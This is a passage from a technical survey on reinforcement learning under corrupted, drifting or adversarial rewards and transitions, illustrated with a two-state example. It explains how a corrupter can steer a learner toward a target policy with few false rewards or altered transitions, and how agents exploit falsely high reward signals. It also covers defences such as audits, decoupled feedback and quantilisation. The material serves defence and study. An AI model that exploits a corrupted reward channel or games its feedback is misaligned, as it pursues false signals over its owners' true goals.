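| 1–1,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | stays |
| 1,001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | moves to state 2 |
| 1,002–2,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | stays |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 | stays |
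| 3,001 | 1 | 2 | 1 | moves to state 1 |
| 3,002–4,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | stays |

In each state, button 1 has moved the agent once in 1,001 tries, and button 2 has never moved it in 999 tries. In the MDP estimated from the pooled data, crossing therefore takes 1,001 steps on average, although it never actually took more than one.

UCRL2's proof bounds the span of the optimistic bias by the true diameter, but here the confidence set may contain no MDP with a small diameter. Because of the confidence widths, the smallest diameter in the set grows only as about √W. With the published widths, it's about 4 for the window of 4,000 steps, but more than 100 for a window of 4 million. The regret bound grows with this diameter.

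Cheung and colleagues' remedy is to widen the transition intervals by a further amount η. If the current transition probabilities lie in the widened set, the old argument works again, at an extra cost of about D·η per step. If they don't, the transitions must have changed by more than η within the window, which uses up part of the variation budget. This can affect only about B_p·W/η steps in total. Balancing the two costs gives η = √((B_p + 1)·W/T), or about 0.07 in the two-state example, and dynamic regret of order

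D · (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · √A · T^(3/4),

where D is now the largest diameter at any time.

A user who doesn't know the variation budgets can let a second algorithm set W and η. This algorithm divides the run into blocks and treats each pair of settings as an action in a bandit problem, with the reward collected during the block as feedback. Because the starting state of a block depends on earlier choices, the second algorithm must work against an adaptive adversary. The regret has the same order as when the budgets are known.

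The extra width isn't always necessary. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version of the same work, show that a window alone is enough if, for every pair of states, some action always has at least a fixed positive probability of moving the agent from the first to the second. The two buttons violate this condition because neither always moves the agent. The two-state example satisfies it as long as only the rewards drift. In the inventory problems they study, a mild condition on demand is sufficient. Someone who can verify such a condition can do without η.

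These guarantees apply when the environment really changes. If only the records are false, a learner that forgets old data is easier to mislead. With the 10,000-step window, 5,000 steps of reversed rewards are enough to make the learner prefer y, while a learner with 500,000 genuine steps on record would need 500,000 reversed steps. The windowed learner also recovers sooner once the false reports stop, so a window helps against short faults but not against a persistent corrupter.

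### Rewards and transitions chosen by an adversary

Some learners assume nothing about how the rewards change. Schlisselberg and colleagues trace this line of work to Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour. Their *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009) treats a continuing task with known, fixed transitions. An adversary can choose new rewards at every step, and the learner then sees the rewards of all state-action pairs, including those it didn't visit.

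The method runs a separate expert algorithm in each state, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have scored well. An action's score includes its effect on later rewards under the current policy. The difference in gain between the best fixed policy and the learner's current one is the average of the shortfalls in each state, weighted by the share of time the best policy spends there. In the two-state example, with "always toward x" as the best policy, the weights are 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y. Because the weights add up to 1, the regret bound doesn't grow with the number of states, although the learner incurs some additional regret each time it changes policy.

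Later learners for episodic tasks observe only the rewards of their own actions and have to estimate the transitions. Many optimise the occupancy measure, which is the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step of an episode. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so learning becomes a linear problem over a fixed set as long as the transitions don't change.

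All this work measures regret against the best fixed policy for the rewards the learner receives. This benchmark is suitable if those rewards are real, such as prices that a competitor influences. If they are false, calling the guarantee "adversarial" overstates it, because a learner can satisfy the guarantee and still lose true reward at almost every step, as with the reversed signal.

A corrupter can steer these learners with little corruption too, because their guarantee covers rewards that never change, which makes them no-regret learners in the corrupter's fixed false MDP. In the two-state example, steering them to "switch" takes no more corruption than steering any other no-regret learner, and their guarantee holds throughout.

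Learning is harder when an adversary chooses the transitions. A fixed policy no longer has a fixed occupancy measure, since the adversary can let it reach a good state in one episode but not in the next. Besides the exponential lower bound from the last section, Schlisselberg and colleagues note that low regret is computationally hard to achieve even with full information about every episode.

The best policy may also have to use earlier events in the episode as well as the current state. According to a cited 2026 result of Wang and others, the best achievable regret against such policies is of order √((SA)^H · K), for S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, this is about 3 billion, while the most the learner could lose is 10 million.

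Their own result covers the case where the adversary controls the transitions at only a few steps of each episode, whose number they write as Λ. They separate what the adversary can change from what stays fixed. Suppose that the two-state example restarts after every third step, and the adversary controls the first move. Under "stay put", the agent is in x at the third step with probability 0.9 if the first move led to x and 0.1 if it led to y. If the adversary sends the agent to x with probability f in some episode, the overall chance is

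0.9·f + 0.1·(1 − f).

The adversary can change f between episodes, but the 0.9 and 0.1 stay the same. The learner therefore optimises over these conditional probabilities, which it can learn from many episodes, and treats f as part of the changing losses.

If the Λ adversarial steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, its regret is of order H·√(K·(SA)^(Λ+1)), even against policies with memory. In the earlier example, this formula gives about 200,000 with one adversarial step, or 2% of the maximum loss, and 4 million with three. With four, it gives more than the maximum. If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, the regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K.

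This guarantee again compares the learner with the best policy for the altered transitions and losses, so it doesn't cover false records of the losses. It also doesn't apply directly to an agent that never restarts. Such an agent may return to a vulnerable point any number of times, so there is no small fixed Λ.

### The worst environment in a set

When the designer knows only a set of possible environments, an agent that keeps learning after deployment can often do much better in the worst of them than any fixed policy.

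Suppose the set contains the two-state example and a version with swapped labels, in which "toward x" leads to y with probability 0.9 and "toward y" leads to x with probability 0.9. "Always toward x" has a gain of 0.9 in the original and 0.1 in the swapped version. No fixed policy, even a randomised one, has a worst-case gain above 0.5, because its gain exceeds 0.5 in the original only if its probabilities of playing "toward x" in the two states sum to more than 1, and in the swapped version only if they sum to less than 1. A learner such as UCRL2 learns which version it is in, and its gain approaches 0.9 in both.

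*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* proves this for sets of transition probabilities in general. It assumes known rewards and an adversary that picks one environment from the set and keeps it for the whole run. The core of the argument is short:

1. In any environment, no policy has a higher average reward than the optimal gain there. The worst-case average of any policy is therefore at most the lowest optimal gain in the set.
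2. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than T throughout the set has an average reward that approaches the optimal gain in each environment.
3. Its worst-case average is therefore the lowest optimal gain in the set, which by step 1 is the best possible.

Earlier methods for robust planning mostly require the set to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the worst transitions for each state independently of the others. Rectangularity restores a Bellman-type equation but often describes the uncertainty badly. The swapped labels affect both states or neither. Estimating all the transitions from one data set also links their errors, and a hidden factor, such as a patient's genetic background, can affect many transitions at once. The argument above doesn't need rectangularity, but it does need a learner with sublinear regret on the whole set. Weak communication guarantees that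 such a learner exists. Without it, every policy may have linear regret, as the Heaven or Hell problem shows.

The result also depends on the adversary keeping its choice from one step to the next. If it tossed a coin before every step to decide whether to swap the labels, every action would lead to x half the time, and no learner could do better than 0.5.

Long-run optimality can hide very poor performance at the start. An agent that plays the worst policy for its first million steps and then learns properly has the same long-run average as one that learns from the beginning. The paper therefore defines a transient value,

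TV(T) = E[r₁ + … + r_T] − T · (lowest optimal gain in the set).

A typical learner's transient value falls without limit in the worst environment, because the learner never stops exploring. If its regret grows as √T, its transient value can fall as −√T.

The paper's alternative plays the best policy for the worst environment in the set and tests statistically whether the observed transitions fit that environment. It explores only if they don't, by switching to an ordinary learner for the rest of the current epoch. Later epochs are longer and use stricter tests, so false alarms become rarer. As a result, the transient value never falls below a constant of the same order as the span.

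For example, suppose that in the swapped version "toward y" leads to x with a probability of only 0.8. The optimal gain there is 0.8, which makes it the worst environment, so the agent starts with "always toward y". If the swapped version is real, the agent already has the best policy and needs no exploration. If the original is real, "toward y" leads to x only 10% of the time, and a test with a one-in-a-million error rate detects this after about 12 steps. By then the agent has lost about 8 units of reward relative to 0.8 per step, and it starts to learn. The optimal gain is now 0.9, and the surplus of 0.1 per step eventually makes up for the reward lost to exploration.

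The benchmark here is the worst-case gain of 0.8, so a good transient value doesn't imply low regret in the easier environment. The test also relies on genuine records of the states. If learning has to stop at deployment, the learner can't use this approach, and the best worst-case gain in the original swapped-label example is 0.5.

### Which defence fits which threat

The first row of the table recalls the UCRL2 allowance from the previous section. The other rows cover the methods above.

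| Threat | Defence | What it achieves, and against which benchmark | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards with a known total C | Wider reward intervals | True regret of order √T + C | C must be small compared with T |
| A fixed share of false rewards, on steps the corrupter can't choose | Range check, median or trimmed mean (Maity and Mitra) | Accurate discounted values, up to a permanent error if rewards are noisy | No regret bound; trimming can remove rare genuine rewards |
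| Attacks that a designer can simulate | Training against attackers (Sasnauskas and colleagues) | Low true regret in short experiments | No proof; weak against unfamiliar attacks |
| Real, limited drift | Sliding window with wider transition intervals (Cheung and colleagues) | Regret of order T^(3/4) against the best policy at each step | Follows persistent false records |
| Real rewards that change arbitrarily, with fixed transitions | Adversarial-reward learners | Low regret against the best fixed policy for the rewards received | No protection of true reward if the records are false |
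| Arbitrary transitions at a few steps of each episode | Conditional occupancy measures (Schlisselberg and colleagues) | Regret of order √K against the best policy for the altered episodes | Exponential in the number of such steps; needs restarts |
| One fixed environment from a known set | Continued learning, with a test to limit early losses | The highest possible worst-case average reward | Needs genuine records and a way back from every mistake |
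| Rewards that are always wrong in some states | None of the above | No guarantee on true regret | Needs information from outside the reward signal |

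## Checking rewards against independent information

When a corrupter has steered a learner, the learner's own data show no sign of it. In the earlier example, false rewards for "toward x" steered the two-state learner to "always toward y". After a million steps, its observed regret is low, its policy has settled and about 99% of its recorded rewards are genuine. Its average reward is close to 0.1, the highest gain available in the environment it observes. Detecting the loss of 0.8 per step would require the true rewards for "toward x", but every recorded reward for that action is false.

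To find the corruption, the owner needs a source of information that the corrupter can't alter, such as a second sensor, a bank statement or a human inspection. Such a source is also the only remedy when the reward channel is permanently wrong in some states.

### Why the reward signal alone is not enough

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study such a channel, in which a fixed function f_s turns the true reward in each state s into the observed one. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor these functions, only a class of environments that it may be in. Its score is its worst-case true regret over the class. The theorem mentioned earlier, that no agent can do better than half the worst possible score if every reward function and corruption is allowed, has a short proof. It pairs each environment with a mirror image:

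1. Replace every true reward r by 1 − r, and adjust the functions f_s so that the observed rewards stay the same. The result is another environment in the class.
2. The agent receives the same observations in both, so it behaves in the same way. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at each step, and to t over t steps.
3. The policy that earns least in the first environment earns most in its mirror image. The agent's two regrets therefore add up to the highest possible total reward in the first environment minus the lowest, which is the largest regret any agent can have there.
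4. At least one of the two regrets is half of this difference or more. Choosing the environment with the largest difference gives the theorem.

Without assumptions, an agent can sometimes have a smaller worst-case loss than a random one, so the claim in the paper's conclusion that no agent can outperform a random one is slightly too strong. For example, if random actions keep an agent in one of two states 99% of the time, it can lose 0.99 per step, while an agent that divides its time equally between the states loses at most 0.5.

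Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent can move to any of ten states in one step, and their true rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Two states are corrupt, so that the best appears to give 0.1 and the worst appears to give 1. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the worst state and stays there, getting 0.9 less per step than it could. Everitt and colleagues prove that the same can happen to almost any Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. The agent can't tell from its data which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever observed value its prior favours. In some environment of the class, the state with that observed value is a bad one.

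An agent that maximises observed reward tends to return to states whose observed rewards are falsely high, because it learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, and each visit shows it the same false reward. In the two-state example, suppose the true reward in x is 0.9 and the channel reports 1 in y. "Always toward y" then has an observed gain of 0.99 and a true gain of 0.09, while the best policy has a true gain of 0.81. Unlike the steered learner, this one has a record in which about 90% of the rewards are false, so a few random checks would find the problem if the owner has another way to learn the true reward in y.

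### Learning a state's reward from other states

Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward of another. In state s, the agent sees a randomly chosen state s' and a reported reward for s', or a blank if s provides no information about s'. The corruption depends on s, the state the agent is in. For example, a robot that may get false reports about everything while in the shower can get a true report about the shower while in the kitchen.

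Suppose the agent in the two-state example receives reports about both states wherever it is, and at most one state corrupts its reports. If the reports in x and in y both give a reward of 1 for x and 0 for y, they must be true, because otherwise both states would have given false reports. An ordinary agent observes only a reward of 1 while in x and 0 while in y, so it can rule out only the case where both are false.

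If the two states' reports disagree, the agent can't tell which is right. The general condition for recovering the true rewards therefore asks for more. If at most q states corrupt their reports, then for every state s', either

- at least one state known to be safe provides reports about s', or
- more than 2q states do.

In the second case, at most q reports are false, so the majority is right. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails this condition whenever an unsafe state may be corrupt, because the only reports about a state come from that state. Inferring rewards from a person's actions may fail it too, because those actions mainly concern states within the person's reach. A supervisor who evaluates recorded situations in a laboratory can satisfy the condition. But the theorem covers errors in transmitting the evaluations, not errors of judgement, so a supervisor who overrates y everywhere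 would still mislead the agent.

The proof that decoupled feedback restores sublinear true regret combines two phases. The agent first moves at random until it has received enough reports to determine every reward. It then runs UCRL2 with those rewards as known quantities and an error probability of 1/√t, where t is the planned number of steps. The expected true regret is at most

N + c·D·S·√(A·t·log t) + √t,

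where c is a constant, N bounds the expected length of the first phase, and √t covers the chance that UCRL2's guarantee fails. Since N doesn't depend on t, the regret is sublinear even though the corruption never stops.

The published N is 4·D·A^(2D)·S³. This is about 166 steps in the two-state example, but about 9 × 10¹⁶ with 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 20. The bound is so large because it assumes the agent finds each state by a random walk. An agent that travels to the states deliberately should need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

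### Choosing at random among states that look good

If no independent reports are available, the agent can avoid relying on the single highest observed reward. A quantilising agent, an idea from Taylor (2016), explores all states, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold, and stays there. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Under favourable conditions, including plentiful high rewards and the ability to stay in any state, Everitt and colleagues bound the average true regret per step by

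1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. It doesn't shrink with time, so a quantilising agent isn't a no-regret learner.

An experiment tested the idea on a small grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table shows average rewards per step.

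| Agent | Observed, 1 goal | True, 1 goal | True, 2 goals | True, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

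Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because a run that picked the corrupt tile stayed there. With four goals, the standard deviation was about 0.3 to 0.4.

The results with one goal are worse than the method's definition implies. At every threshold tested, only the goal and the corrupt tile should qualify once the agent has excluded the empty tiles, so choosing evenly between them would give an average true reward of 0.45. The agent with a threshold of 0.8 got 0.049, so it must have ended up on the corrupt tile in most runs. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid because too many of its tiles give low rewards.

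Later work kept the experiment's main device, a true score that the agent can't see. Leike and colleagues (2017) built the test suite *AI Safety Gridworlds* around such hidden scores. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested a form of quantilization that interpolates between imitating demonstrations and maximising the observed reward. In altered versions of two control tasks and a pinball game, it earned more true reward than either imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning.

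*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilisation to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, not just where the reward is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal. The two-state example supports both objections. If y falsely appears as good as x, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between "always toward x" and "always toward y" has an expected gain of 0.5. It loses 0.4 per step on average, and would lose the same amount if y's reward were genuine and x's were false.

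### Auditing the actions the learner has abandoned

Suppose the owner can check any recorded reward against an independent record of the same step, such as an invoice. If 1% of the recorded rewards are false, the probability that 300 randomly chosen checks miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Random checks become less effective as the learner improves. If the steered learner's deviations grow as √T, the share of false entries falls to 0.1% after a hundred million steps. Then 300 checks find none of them 74% of the time, and the owner needs about 3,000 checks to bring that chance back to 5%. Checking only recent steps is even less effective, because under the same growth the current rate of deviations is half the average so far. After a million steps, 300 checks of recent steps miss the corruption 22% of the time, compared with 5% for a random sample of all steps.

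A better audit samples each state-action pair separately. In the steered example, the false rewards are exactly those recorded for "toward x", the action the learner has abandoned, so checking one reward from each of the four pairs is certain to find the corruption.

A more careful corrupter could falsify only some of an action's rewards. But to make the target policy best without changing the target's own rewards, it must lower the average reward of some other state-action pair by χ, the reduction calculated in the section on steering. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each false report changes a reward by at most 1, so the corrupter must falsify at least a fraction χ of that pair's rewards. The chance that k random checks of the pair all miss the false reports is then at most about (1 − χ)^k.

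For the target "switch", χ is 0.56 for the action "toward x" in state x. Four checks of each state-action pair, or 16 in total, miss the corruption at most 4% of the time, and the number of checks needed doesn't grow with T. A target only slightly worse than the best policy may need a much smaller change. At χ = 0.01, the owner needs about 300 checks of the affected pair.

The state-action pairs the learner uses most also need checking. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, steering the learner to the policy "always toward y" requires false rewards for "toward y" itself at almost every step. States with wrongly high rewards also appear among the most-visited pairs. In both cases, one or two checks of a frequently used pair are usually enough to reveal the false rewards.

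An audit after the fact can't recover lost reward. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learner request verified rewards as it explores. Their simplest method verifies every reward until it has identified the best action with an error probability of 1/T, then plays that action and ignores further rewards. It needs on the order of log T/Δ² verifications for each inferior action, where Δ is that action's gap to the best one. With a gap of 0.5 and a million steps, that is about 55 per action, ignoring constants. The regret is of order log T however much the corrupter changes the rewards, and Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve this with substantially fewer than log T verifications.

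The number of verifications needed rises steeply when actions are hard to distinguish. With K actions, a fixed budget of B verifications and unlimited corruption, any learner's worst-case regret is at least of order T·√(K/B). For 10 actions and 1,000 verifications, this bound is about 0.1 per step, ignoring constants. These results are for bandits, and Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to MDPs open.

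In both their method and the combination of decoupled feedback with UCRL2, the learner uses trusted information to determine the rewards, then stops relying on the corruptible channel. It will therefore miss genuine changes in the rewards, so the owner of a system whose rewards drift has to repeat the verification.

### Inferring the true rewards from the corrupter's aim

A planner that receives a finished table of rewards may have no independent information to check them against. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the corrupter makes the smallest change to the table, measured by the sum of squared changes, that gives its target policy a margin of ε.

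Such a corrupter lowers the relative gain of a neighbour only until it is exactly ε below the target's. A neighbour at exactly this distance is therefore suspect, and the true rewards must have the form

true rewards = observed rewards + Σ α · [ψ(neighbour) − ψ(target)],

where the sum runs over the suspect neighbours. Here ψ(π) lists the share of time that policy π spends on each state-action pair, and each α can be any number from zero upwards. The defence picks the policy π with the highest observed score for which

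ψ(π) · [ψ(neighbour) − ψ(target)] ≥ 0 for every suspect neighbour.

Under this condition, undoing the attack cannot lower the policy's score, whatever the values of α, so the defence policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least its observed score. The planner can find this policy efficiently because the problem is linear in ψ.

The theorem is for discounted rewards, but the same algebra works for average reward in an ergodic MDP. For the target "always toward y" and a margin of 0.1, the smallest change lowers the rewards for "toward x" to about 0.45 in x and −0.06 in y, and raises those for "toward y" to about 1.06 in x and 0.55 in y.

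| Policy | Observed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward y (the target) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Stay put | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always toward x | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Coin toss in each state (the defence) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The defence gives up 0.1 of observed gain but achieves 0.4 more true gain than the target. It doesn't find the best policy. "Always toward x" also meets the condition, but the planner can guarantee only 0.4 for it, compared with 0.5 for the coin toss.

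The defence also needs an upper limit on the corrupter's margin. If the true margin exceeds this limit, the defence returns the target policy and gives no protection. But a limit that is too high can make the planner lose reward when nothing has been corrupted. With genuine rewards in the two-state example, "always toward x" beats both its neighbours by 0.4. A planner with a limit of 0.4 or more would treat this as a possible attack and choose actions by coin toss, losing 0.4 per step. A limit of 0.3 would avoid that loss but give no protection against a corrupter that uses a margin of 0.4.

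In simulations on two grid-like environments with 9 and 18 states, the defence clearly improved on the target policy whenever the limit was high enough. Adding random noise to the poisoned rewards weakened the defence, because the planner could no longer identify all the neighbours at exactly the margin. A learner that estimates rewards from noisy data has the same difficulty.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound the loss with the defence relative to the loss without it. The defence roughly halves the loss if actions hardly affect which states the agent visits and the defence policy scores almost as well as the target policy on the observed rewards. In less favourable environments, the defence does worse than following the target policy for some true rewards.

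Their assumption fits an attack on a planner better than one on a learner. Against a learner, an attacker needs less corruption if it leaves the target's own rewards alone, but then the true rewards don't have the form the guarantee requires. In the two-state example the defence still arrives at the coin toss, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Checks that also catch altered transitions

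A corrupter can steer some learners without falsifying any rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues do this by making non-target actions more likely to lead to a low-value state. They leave the transitions for target actions unchanged, so the false feedback is again concentrated on the actions the learner abandons.

In the two-state example, suppose taking "toward x" in state x leads back to x only 5% of the time instead of 90%. "Always toward x" then has a gain of about 0.49, so "switch", with a gain of 0.5, becomes the best policy. Every reward in x is still 1 and every reward in y is still 0, so checking the rewards does not reveal the change.

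The owner has to compare what happened after each action with what should have happened. If a specification says that "toward x" works 90% of the time, ten randomly chosen uses of it in x are enough to distinguish the genuine action from the altered one. The genuine action would lead to x at least five times in all but about 0.015% of such samples, while the altered one would do so in less than 0.015% of them. As with rewards, the owner should sample every state-action pair, because a random sample of all steps would contain few uses of an abandoned action.

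A second position sensor detects false records of the next state. It doesn't help if the corrupter actually moves the agent, because both sensors then correctly report the agent's new position. Only a comparison with a specification, or with tests in a copy of the system that the corrupter can't reach, would reveal the interference.

| Check | False rewards | False record of the next state | Real change in transitions |
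|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for each pair against an independent record | Yes | No | No |
| Trusted reports about other states' rewards | Yes | No | No |
| Positions against a second sensor | No | Yes | No |
| Next states for each pair against a specification or trusted test | No | Yes | Yes |

All the reward checks also assume that the recorded state is correct. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens to decoupled feedback when the agent's signal about its own state is corrupt. The agent may then trust reports from a corrupt state because it believes it is in a safe one.
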